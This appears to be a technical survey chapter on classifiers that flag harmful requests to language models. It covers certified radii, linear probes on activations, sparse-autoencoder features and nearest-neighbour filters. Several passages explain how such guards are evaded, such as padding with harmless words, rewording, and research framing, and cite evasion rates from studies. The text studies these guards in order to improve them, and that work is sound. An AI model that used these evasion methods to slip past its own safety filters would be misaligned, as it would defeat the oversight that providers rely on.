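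These radii are exact for the linear rule, but in general |f(x)|/L is only a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary. For example, the filter's score is 1.5 at (3.5, 1), halfway between two harmful examples, but the nearest point that the filter would pass is 1.94 away.

The new request at (2.4, 2.6) is a harmful request in a harmless setting. It lies 1.71 from the harmful example at (3, 1), which is inside the filter's radius but outside the linear rule's, so the filter will flag it but the linear rule could pass it. In the linear rule, each harmless cue cancels a harmful one, so an adversary can exploit the rule by adding harmless context. The request at (8, 6) has many cues of both kinds. The filter treats it as harmless because it is 6.4 away from the nearest harmful example, even though it has twice as many harmful cues as any example. The tree misses the request at (1.9,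 0), which has no harmless context, because 1.9 is just below the split.

The six examples give no reason to prefer one rule over another. If the three new inputs were harmless instead of harmful, the only rule to classify each one correctly would be the rule that passes it. The largest safe radius doesn't identify the best rule either, because it describes only the area around one point, and (8, 6) is far from that point.

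The way distance is measured is also an assumption. If harmless-context cues counted double, (2.4, 2.6) would be 3.26 away from (3, 1), and the similarity filter would miss it too, even though the filter would still classify all six examples correctly.

### When a rule can be both accurate and smooth

The data limit how smooth an accurate rule can be. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out that if two training examples with different labels lie very close together, any rule that fits both must have a large Lipschitz constant L. If their scores are 1 and −1 and they are 0.1 apart, L is at least 2/0.1 = 20, so neither has a guaranteed radius above 0.05.

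Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a converse. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data there is always a rule that makes no errors and whose decisions can't flip within a distance of r. With two classes, the score is

f(x) = [d(x, harmless) − d(x, harmful)] / 2r,

where d(x, harmful) is the distance from x to the nearest harmful input, and d(x, harmless) is the same for harmless inputs. The proof is short:

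1. Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t. Their difference changes by at most 2t, and f by at most t/r, so L is at most 1/r.
2. A harmful input is at distance 0 from the harmful class and at least 2r from the harmless class, so its score is at least 1. By the same reasoning a harmless input scores −1 or less.
3. The safe radius of every input is therefore at least 1 divided by 1/r, which is r.

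Among the six examples, the closest pair with different labels is (3, 1) and (1, 3). They are 2.83 apart, so r is 1.41, and the linear rule above gives every example at least that radius. Most rules that separate the examples give at least one of them a smaller radius. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) explains that many straight lines may separate two classes, but only one is as far as possible from both. The tree's split at x₁ = 2 also separates the classes, but it is only 1 away from the nearest examples. Finding the line farthest from both classes requires training examples near the boundary. If (3, 1) were missing from the training data, the line farthest from the remaining five examples would be x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, and a request at (3, 1) would have a radius of 1.06.

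The theorem also requires the separation to hold for every input that could occur. The smallest gap between classes in a sample can be larger than the true gap, but never smaller. Adding (2.4, 2.6) to the harmful class reduces the smallest gap in the sample from 2.83 to 1.46. Yang and colleagues' rule, built from the original six examples, would allow this request because it is closer to the harmless example (1, 3) than to any harmful one.

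Work on text classifiers sometimes relies on a much weaker condition. *Reflex-Guard* requires only that the average harmful embedding and the average harmless embedding be some minimum distance apart, which can be true even when the two classes overlap heavily. In the small example, adding (2.4, 2.6) to the harmful class almost halves the closest gap but only reduces the distance between the averages from 3.77 to 3.27.

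Yang and colleagues checked their premise on four collections of images. Apart from a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures, the distance between images with different labels was at least three times the size of the largest alteration that attackers usually make in tests. An accurate and robust rule therefore exists for these images, but existing training methods didn't produce it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images but none of those an attacker had altered. The most robust of the networks trained to be smooth scored 84.7% on unaltered images and 52.3% on altered ones.

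Lack of data may be part of the reason. Prach and Lampert (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) argue that robust classifiers that generalise are hard to learn and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. Brau and colleagues say their measurements on CIFAR-10 imply that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Distance and harm in text

None of the four datasets contains text, and there is more reason to doubt that similar inputs belong to the same class when those inputs are text. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a one-word edit to a request can change whether a provider should allow it.

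The homework helper may not write pupils' essays, so "Write my essay on Hamlet" breaks its rules and "Mark my essay on Hamlet" does not. If the features are word counts, the distance between these two requests is √2, or 1.41, because they differ by one word removed and one added. A pupil could reword the forbidden request as "I need eight hundred words about the Danish prince by Friday, ready to hand in." This version shares no words with the original. It removes five words and adds fifteen, so the distance is √20, or 4.47. If a similarity filter stores the original request, any radius wide enough to catch the rewording would also flag the request for marking, which is closer to the original.

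Pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording are easy to produce. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) used a language model to write a harmless counterpart for each request in AdvBench, with as few changes as possible. In one pair, a request for a script that can "exploit" software vulnerabilities becomes a request for one that can "identify" them.

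Embeddings are meant to give a better measure of distance, and to some extent they do. *Reflex-Guard* reports that its embeddings capture the intent of a prompt as well as its keywords. But it also reports that framing a harmful request as research or education moves the request's embedding between the harmful and harmless clusters, like the new point at (2.4, 2.6).

A developer can also train features that don't depend on vocabulary. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available guard model, pairs harmful prompts with 155,769 harmless versions that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming words, but change the purpose. A model can't tell the prompts in a pair apart by topic, so training pushes it towards features that reflect purpose. This works only if the prompts don't also differ in unintended ways, such as tone, because the model could learn to use those differences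 instead.

How well separated harmful and harmless requests look depends on which harmless requests are in the sample. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tried to detect harmful prompts from trends in a language model's internal uncertainty. AdvBench prompts were well separated from everyday requests, but less so from the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which often touch on crime or drugs. One of these is a request for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which many providers would call harmful. Requests near the boundary may therefore have disputed labels as well as being close together.

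Evidence on how much rewording affects classifiers is mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts without changing their meaning and counted how often six guard models changed their verdicts. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped, compared with less than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. In this test, a confident "unsafe" score didn't mean that a text was far from the decision boundary, although round rates such as 50% and 75% suggest that some of the groups were small.

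*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that rewording English text had almost no effect on the verdicts of guards for AI agents. It tested six kinds of rewording and subtracted the rate at which verdicts also changed in a placebo condition. Across all rewordings, the remaining rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 percentage points for any guard. Some styles did change false positive rates. For example, polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

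The two results may be compatible. If a guard confidently classifies most texts as safe, a pooled rate can be close to zero even when many of its few "unsafe" verdicts are fragile. The studies also used different guards.

Language models that answer requests seem especially sensitive to wording when a request could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave models five paraphrases of each such request. In 25.4% of the sets, some paraphrases got a safe reply and others an unsafe one. These results are for replies, not classifier verdicts, but a classifier also has to draw its boundary among these requests.

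### What a guarantee in feature space covers

The safe radius covers only the step from features to score, not the earlier step from text to features. For the linear rule, it guarantees that a rewording of the request at (3, 1) stays flagged if its features move by less than 1.41. A guarantee about the text would also need a limit on how far a rewording can move the features, which the radius does not provide. Changing a single word might move them by more than 1.41.

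In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how much text such a guarantee can cover. Their classifiers recognised medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each example, extending 0.005 in each direction. They then used a verification program to prove that the classifier gives every point in a cube the same label. They also generated reworded sentences and counted how many had embeddings inside any of the cubes.

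| Task | Cube half-width | Cubes verified | Reworded sentences inside a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Medical queries | 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |

Nearly all the small cubes can be verified, but nearly all contain no sentences. For medical queries, they held 10 of 11,209 reworded sentences. Larger cubes contain more sentences, but the proof usually fails. Casadio and colleagues got better results on both counts by drawing each region around a sentence and its rewordings, so that its shape follows the meaning more closely. They warn that even a verified region may contain a sentence of the opposite class if the embedding puts it there, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

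Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applied the idea to toxic comments, using a small classifier that reads a comment word by word and keeps a running summary. A training penalty made the effect of changing any one word fade as the classifier read on. This raised the share of correctly classified comments with a guarantee from 41% to 59%, at a radius of 0.0001 in each coordinate. An average typo moves a word's embedding further than that, though Thapliyal cautions that this comparison is rough. At ten times the radius, the share was 25.7%.

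The guarantee applies only to this toy classifier. Thapliyal also built a larger detector of harmful requests, which has no certificate. It did well on fixed tests but failed on most of the directly worded requests when attackers could adapt to it. A linear probe on averaged word embeddings can seemingly be certified, although Thapliyal says it cannot. If no coordinate of any word's embedding changes by more than δ, neither does any coordinate of the average, so the probe's score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Brau and colleagues say that linear rules in general are trivial to certify, though their certificates may cover only tiny changes.

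*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models without using distances between texts. It draws a box around the activations that known harmful prompts produce just before a guard's final step, then checks whether the guard would flag every point in the box. Checking the lowest-scoring corner is enough, because the final step is linear apart from a rescaling that preserves order. In the six-example illustration, the box around the harmful examples runs from 3 to 4 in x₁ and from 0 to 1 in x₂. The linear rule's lowest-scoring corner is (3, 1), with a score of 2, so the rule flags the whole box. None of the three newcomers falls inside the box.

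Kezins and colleagues tested three toxicity classifiers they had trained, using boxes in activation space drawn from known harmful prompts. Every box contained points that the classifier would pass. These failures may not correspond to real requests, because a box has empty corners and a point in activation space can't be turned back into text. But some of the harmful prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the classifiers' normal thresholds, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had caught all 100 harmful prompts in its ordinary test. The method doesn't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples, because they get no box, and it doesn't check how the language model turns a prompt into activations.

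Brau and colleagues mention work that defines distance on the text itself and certifies a classifier against a given number of edits to its input. This removes the gap between features and text, but a small edit can still change whether a request is harmful. If a classifier flags "Write my essay on Hamlet" and has a certificate covering one changed word, it must also flag "Mark my essay on Hamlet".

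## Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. It needs very little computation. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) found that a linear probe added 0.055 milliseconds to a request, while Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 added 381 milliseconds. This speed helps explain why production systems such as the one Cunningham and colleagues describe use linear probes.

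### The rule

For a request with features x₁ to x_d, the score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where w₁ to w_d are the weights and b, the bias, is the score of a request whose features are all zero. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Logistic regression picks the weights and bias that minimise a total penalty over the training examples. Each example adds −log of the probability the model assigned to its correct label, so confident mistakes add the most. Developers usually add a further penalty on large weights to make the model rely less on chance patterns in the training data.

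Suppose the homework helper's classifier uses word counts. Its weights are 1.5 for "write", 1.0 for "essay", −2.0 for "mark" and zero for every other word, and its bias is −1.5. "Write my essay on Hamlet" scores 1.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. "Mark my essay on Hamlet" scores −2.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5, or 8%.

The same formula applies to embeddings and activations, but their features have no names. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained one logistic regression on word counts and another on activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the second regression used 4,096 numbers from one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt. He rescaled each number to have the same spread across the training prompts, so that no feature could dominate just by having large values.

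### Evidence that adds up

A linear rule gives a word the same weight whatever else the request contains, so it can't treat the word as harmful in one context and harmless in another. Suppose the school lets its helper correct essays and write practice quizzes, but not write essays or correct quizzes that count towards a grade. The two forbidden requests, "write essay" and "correct quiz", have the same combined score as the two permitted ones, "write quiz" and "correct essay", because each pair uses the same four words. No choice of weights can therefore put both forbidden requests above the threshold and both permitted ones below it.

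Better features can let a linear model account for combinations of words. A developer could count word pairs as well as single words, and give "write essay" its own weight. A linear probe on a language model's activations can use more than word pairs, because the language model has already combined the words.

XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, is a good test of whether a classifier uses more than vocabulary, because both classes contain the same alarming words. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, and tested classifiers on each group after training them on the other seven. The activation probe's AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, depending on the language model. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was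 0.03 to 0.20. The probes evidently used more than vocabulary, but they still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts from these other sources that sounded harmful.

### One direction for every kind of harm

The weights are an arrow in feature space. Moving a request along the arrow raises its score, while moving it at right angles does not change the score. This holds at any distance from the training examples, which is why the linear rule in the six-example illustration could flag a request far from all of them. A new kind of harm is therefore easy to detect if it shifts the features in the same direction as the old kinds, even if the request is otherwise unfamiliar.

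There is good evidence for such a direction in some collections of requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found one in each of 12 language models, and these directions also worked on three harm benchmarks not used in training. A hundred labelled examples of each class were enough to fit a direction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on harmful requests with some jailbreaks and tested them on other datasets with other jailbreaks. To the researchers' surprise, the linear probes were nearly perfect.

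Probes do worse on requests that are harmful for different reasons than those they were trained on. Das and Fioretto trained a probe on general jailbreaks and tested it on attempts to extract private information from an insurance assistant. Its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether such a request is allowed depends on who is asking, since an insurance agent may need a client's policy details but have no right to a diagnosis. There is no obvious reason why a direction learned from requests that are harmful whoever sends them would capture this distinction.

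They also compared the probe directions for two privacy settings, insurance and scheduling. The average cosine between them was about 0, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is weaker evidence than the failed transfer, because one model can contain several directions that each detect the same thing. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports two nearly perpendicular directions for harm at a single layer, one found by reading the last token and the other by taking the maximum over all tokens. Removing the last-token direction barely affected the other.

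Linear probes may be interchangeable if their directions differ by less than a right angle. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models and applied them unchanged to later versions of those models, in which the direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17° to 35°. On XSTest, the probes' AUC fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose.

How well a single direction works also depends on the language model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) computed the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one for each of several datasets. On Gemma-4-12B, these directions differed widely, with an average cosine of 0.18, and a direction computed from all but one dataset separated harmful from harmless requests in the remaining dataset with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B.

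### Reading a decision from the weights

A linear model's score is the sum of its bias and each feature's weight times its value. For "Write my essay on Hamlet", "write" adds 1.5, "essay" adds 1.0 and the bias subtracts 1.5, for a score of 1.0. A reviewer can see why the classifier flagged the request, and that it would have passed without "write".

The weights show what the classifier computed, but they are not a reliable guide to which words are signs of harm. Suppose "forge" and "signature" always appear together in the training data, and the two together should add 2 to the score. Weights of 1 and 1 fit the data, but so do 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. A penalty on the squares of the weights leads to 1 and 1. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for 1 and 1 as for 2 and 0, so the result may depend on a detail of the software. With no penalty, the weights could even be 5 and −3. A request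 that contains "signature" without "forge" would then get a lower score because of that word, even though the training data had no such requests.

A more basic problem with activations is that the individual numbers usually have no meaning of their own. For example, the rule s = x₁ − x₂ depends equally on two features. If we describe the same requests with u = (x₁ − x₂)/1.41 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/1.41, the rule becomes s = 1.41u. Every decision is the same, but now only one feature matters. Similarly, which activations have the largest weights depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

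Running the classifier on a large amount of varied text and seeing what scores highest is often more informative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this with a probe trained to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. Across 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

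### What sparse autoencoder features add

SAE features are meant to break activations into parts that people can name. If one feature responds to weapons and another to fiction, a developer can interpret the classifier's weights again. Researchers also hoped that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features would learn fewer shortcuts and so do better on unfamiliar data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features on 113 classification tasks covering many subjects besides safety. For each task, they took the features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five ordinary classifiers trained on raw activations. To imitate a developer's choice, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. The SAE method did best on validation data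 for 14 tasks, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average test result. SAE features also didn't help when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than SAE features. In one task, which was to recognise sentences that mention a living room, a single SAE feature described as detecting such mentions had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A developer could not have learned this from the description, and a feature described as "requests for weapons" could be just as narrow.

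The results on harm are similar. In tests by Smith and colleagues, no single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features combined could, but they did clearly worse than a linear probe on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded information about harm. In Fomin's tests on Gemma-3-27B, however, SAE features beat raw activations.

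SAE features are readable, which helped Smith and colleagues find faults in their training data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed this difference before comparing the classifiers, which they say was a little unfair to SAEs because the linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on it. They think they could have found the faults without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find similar faults with ordinary probes.

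Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that evaluations may underestimate SAEs by using clean labels and test data close to the training data. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested with wrong labels and shifted data, though only eight of their tasks involved a shift. Das and Fioretto needed about four million times as much computation to train their SAE as to train their linear probe, and the SAE version had a slightly higher false positive rate. A developer who can download a ready-made SAE avoids most of that computation.

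### Do probes learn harm or phrasing?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the activations of seven language models, using a support vector machine, which they treat as a linear method. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sources was at least 98.8%, but the probes caught only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from new sources. The table shows three of the seven models. Dolly, in the last column, is another collection of harmless prompts.

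| Language model | Harmful training data | HarmBench detected | AdvBench detected | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
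| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. To support this, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. Naive Bayes is also linear. It weights each word separately, by the logarithm of how much more common the word is in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that the two sources were easy to tell apart, but a probe could match naive Bayes on easy data while using quite different information.

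A more direct experiment used GPT-4o to make harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests then classified the new versions, with reported accuracies of 8% to 37%. Because the new versions were harmless, these figures mean that the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared.

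| Language model | AdvBench rewrites flagged, phrasing kept | AdvBench rewrites flagged, phrasing changed | HarmBench rewrites flagged, phrasing kept | HarmBench rewrites flagged, phrasing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

These probes clearly depended on phrasing, but some of the effect may have come from odd wording. The researchers told GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words with ones that look or sound similar, which can produce odd requests. One example in their instructions turns laundering money into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing could have removed the oddness along with the original phrasing.

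Alarming words were often enough to trigger the probes too. On the harmless half of XSTest, false positive rates ran from 40% to 80%.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Each of these probes was trained on only one harmful source and one harmless source, so any consistent difference between the two could serve as a shortcut. Grammar is a likely one, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains many commands. A probe that classified questions as harmful and commands as harmless would miss most of AdvBench, which consists largely of commands.

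Training on more sources seems to help. Fomin's probe on Llama detected more of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but his test was easier because the training data included one benchmark when he tested on the other.

More sources may not be necessary. Smith and colleagues also started from one harmful source and one harmless one, HarmBench and Alpaca, and their probes did very well on new data. They had made the formatting uniform and added harmless prompts that contained a harmful request word for word, such as a request to count the words in it. Because alarming words then appear in both classes, a probe can't rely on them to separate the two. A probe could still memorise the harmless text around the requests, but the test prompts used different surrounding text. The added prompts plausibly explain the better result, but this isn't proven, because the two studies also differ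 in the language model and the tokens they used.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, not AUC, so some of the misses may have occurred because the threshold did not suit the new sources. This is unlikely to explain all of them, because at that threshold the Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged harmless prompts from Dolly (20.8%) about as often as harmful prompts from AdvBench (21.7%) and HarmBench (16.5%).

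David and Fomin left out one dataset at a time from a collection of 13 and measured ranking and detection separately. Across three language models, linear probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on AdvBench and 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 21% to 78% of AdvBench and 17% to 31% of HarmBench. Probes trained on varied data therefore learn something that carries over to new sources, but often not enough for a provider that can tolerate few false alarms.

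### Asking the model to classify first

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were harmful, the models labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, so they could evidently recognise harm that the probes missed. David and Fomin tried to make this information easier for a probe to detect by adding a short instruction after the user's message and taking the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the reply.

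They compared several instructions to find out which part of the wording matters. One stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean, and another told the model to read the message carefully. Others asked it to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign", or as "A" or "B" without explaining what the letters meant. The table gives the average change in points over nine held-out datasets, compared with adding no instruction.

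| Added text | AUC, Llama | AUC, Qwen | AUC, Gemma | Detection at 1% false positives, Llama | Detection, Qwen | Detection, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The meaningless labels do about as well as the meaningful ones by AUC. At a strict threshold the meaningful labels do better, at least on Llama, where they raised detection by 19.6 points and the meaningless labels lowered it. David and Fomin caution that results at a single strict threshold are noisy, but they advise developers to name the real classes. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak. With the meaningful labels, the Llama probe's AUC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and its detection rate at 1%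 false positives rose from 24% to 45%.

David and Fomin present the A/B result as a partial answer to the criticism that probes rely on trigger words, because the gain appears even when the instruction contains no words related to attacks. This doesn't quite answer the criticism, since the trigger words that concerned Wang and colleagues are in the user's request, and adding text after the request doesn't remove them. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now detects real harmfulness. Testing it on the harmless rewrites would show whether the added instruction makes it less dependent on phrasing.

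### How small changes add up

An adversary can exploit the fact that evidence adds up. Suppose they can change each feature by at most ε. If the change in feature i is δᵢ, the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_d δ_d.

Each term is at least −ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when the feature moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The largest possible drop is therefore

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

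When there are many features, no single one has to change much. The table compares 10 features with 1,000 for ε = 0.1. In both cases the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, so each weight is smaller with 1,000 features. The request starts with a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 0.316 | 0.0316 |
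| Sum of absolute weights | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| Typical change if each feature moves up or down at random | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest drop an adversary can cause | 0.316 | 3.16 |
| Probability of harm after that drop | 66% | 10% |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so adding features doesn't change their typical effect, but deliberate changes all push the same way, so their effect grows with the square root of the number of features. A classifier can therefore be very stable under accidental rewording and still be easy to evade.

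For activations, the formula gives a worst case that an adversary may be unable to reach. The adversary can only choose words, and each word changes thousands of activations at once, some in directions that raise the score. An adversary has more control over word counts, because adding a word changes only that word's count.

In the early 2000s, many email filters added up the evidence from individual words, and spammers exploited this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) modelled the problem as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest changes that get a message through and the filter's designer anticipates them. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured the effect of adding words typical of legitimate email to spam, using two linear filters, naive Bayes and a form of logistic regression. Without any feedback from the filter, adding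 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages, 30 words were enough.

### Limiting the weights

One defence against an adversary who adds harmless words to a message is to cap the size of every weight. Suppose a harmful message scores 3 and the threshold is 0. Two harmless words with a weight of −1.5 each bring the score down to the threshold. With a cap of 0.25, the adversary needs at least 12 words.

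The cap also limits the evidence of harm. With the homework helper's bias of −1.5, the five words of "Write my essay on Hamlet" can raise the score to −0.25 at most, so the classifier can't flag the request. The developer could raise the bias, but this would also bring every harmless request closer to the threshold.

A cap can also make small changes to many features more effective. It forces the classifier to spread its weight over more features, and for a given sum of squares, the sum of absolute weights is largest when all the weights are equal. Putting all the weight on one feature would reduce the largest drop in the table to 0.1, but an adversary able to change that feature freely would not need to change any others. How widely to spread the weight depends on whether the adversary can more easily make a few large changes or many small ones.

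Another defence is to forbid negative weights. If the features are word counts, adding words then can't lower the score, so padding doesn't work. An adversary can still replace the suspicious words, as the pupil did by asking for "eight hundred words about the Danish prince". The guarantee doesn't extend to embeddings or activations, because an added word can lower those features.

Without negative weights, the classifier also can't use any word as evidence that a request is harmless. With the original weights, "Mark the essay I had to write" scores −2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 and passes. If the weight of "mark" must be at least zero and the others stay the same, the request scores at least 1.0, and the classifier refuses it even though it is permitted. Long messages are a problem too, because extra words can raise the score but never lower it. Dividing the counts by message length would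 avoid this, but padding would then lower the score again.

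## Nearest-neighbour filters

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares each new request with stored, labelled examples and decides from the closest ones, whereas a linear model needs only the weights it learned from its examples. The similarity filter and the nearest-neighbour vote are both nearest-neighbour classifiers, but they treat unfamiliar requests very differently.

### The two algorithms

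Both usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (length of u × length of v).

If every embedding has length 1, straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order, because the distance between two embeddings is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity. Otherwise the rankings can differ. In the six-example illustration, the request at (8, 6) is 6.4 away from the nearest harmful example, but its cosine similarity to the harmful example at (3, 1) is 0.95, because cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the cues and not on their number.

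The similarity filter stores only harmful examples:

1. Compute the embedding of every stored example in advance.
2. Compute the embedding of the new request.
3. Find its highest cosine similarity to any stored example.
4. Flag the request if that similarity reaches a threshold τ.

The nearest-neighbour vote stores harmless examples too:

1. Compute and store the embedding and label of every example.
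2. Compute the embedding of the new request and find the k examples most similar to it.
3. Work out the share of those k that are harmful.
4. Flag the request if the share is above one half, or above another threshold the developer has picked.

Neither method trains the decision rule, though the developer still has to choose τ or k, usually by trying several values on labelled data.

Exact search compares the request with every stored example. For 13,811 examples of 1,024 numbers each, that takes about 14 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern computer. For larger collections, developers often use approximate search. One common method sorts the stored vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters closest to the request, so it sometimes misses the nearest neighbour. A filter that takes a vote among neighbours can often reach the same decision using the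 next nearest example instead. But if a filter relies on a similarity threshold and the missed example was the only one above it, the request passes.

### Requests far from every example

Suppose the homework helper's stored examples all concern essays and a pupil asks for a forged absence note. A filter with a similarity threshold passes the request if no stored example is similar enough. A filter that takes a vote always has examples to count, because every request has k nearest neighbours, however distant they are.

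The filter in the six-example illustration passes the request at (8, 6), but a vote with k = 3 flags it because two of its three nearest neighbours are harmful. Those two are at distances of 6.40 and 7.07, and the third, which is harmless, is at 7.28. The same vote labels the request at (6, 8) harmless. Neither label is very reliable, because all six examples are between 6.4 and 8.5 away from each request and the majority depends on small differences between these large distances.

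A filter that passes unfamiliar requests raises fewer false alarms, because most unfamiliar requests are harmless. But it misses any new kind of harm whose embeddings are not close to those of known kinds. A developer can also set a distance limit for the vote and send requests with no close neighbour of either label to a second classifier, which would then have to handle every unusual harmless request too.

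### What a large collection guarantees

Nearest-neighbour votes have a well-known guarantee. Let R* be the error rate of the best possible rule, one that knows the exact probability of harm at every point in feature space. Even this rule makes mistakes where requests with the same features have different labels. Cover and Hart (1967) proved that, as the number of labelled examples grows without limit, the error rate R of a vote with k = 1 settles within

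R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

If the best possible rule is wrong 5% of the time, a filter that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour is eventually wrong at most 9.5% of the time as the collection of examples grows. With enough examples, the neighbour is so close to the new request that their labels are effectively independent draws with the same probability of harm, p. The filter errs when the labels differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The best possible rule errs with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and averaging over all requests gives the bound. Using more neighbours can lower the error rate, which falls to that of the best possible rule if the number of neighbours, k, keeps growing but becomes a vanishing fraction of the collection (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*).

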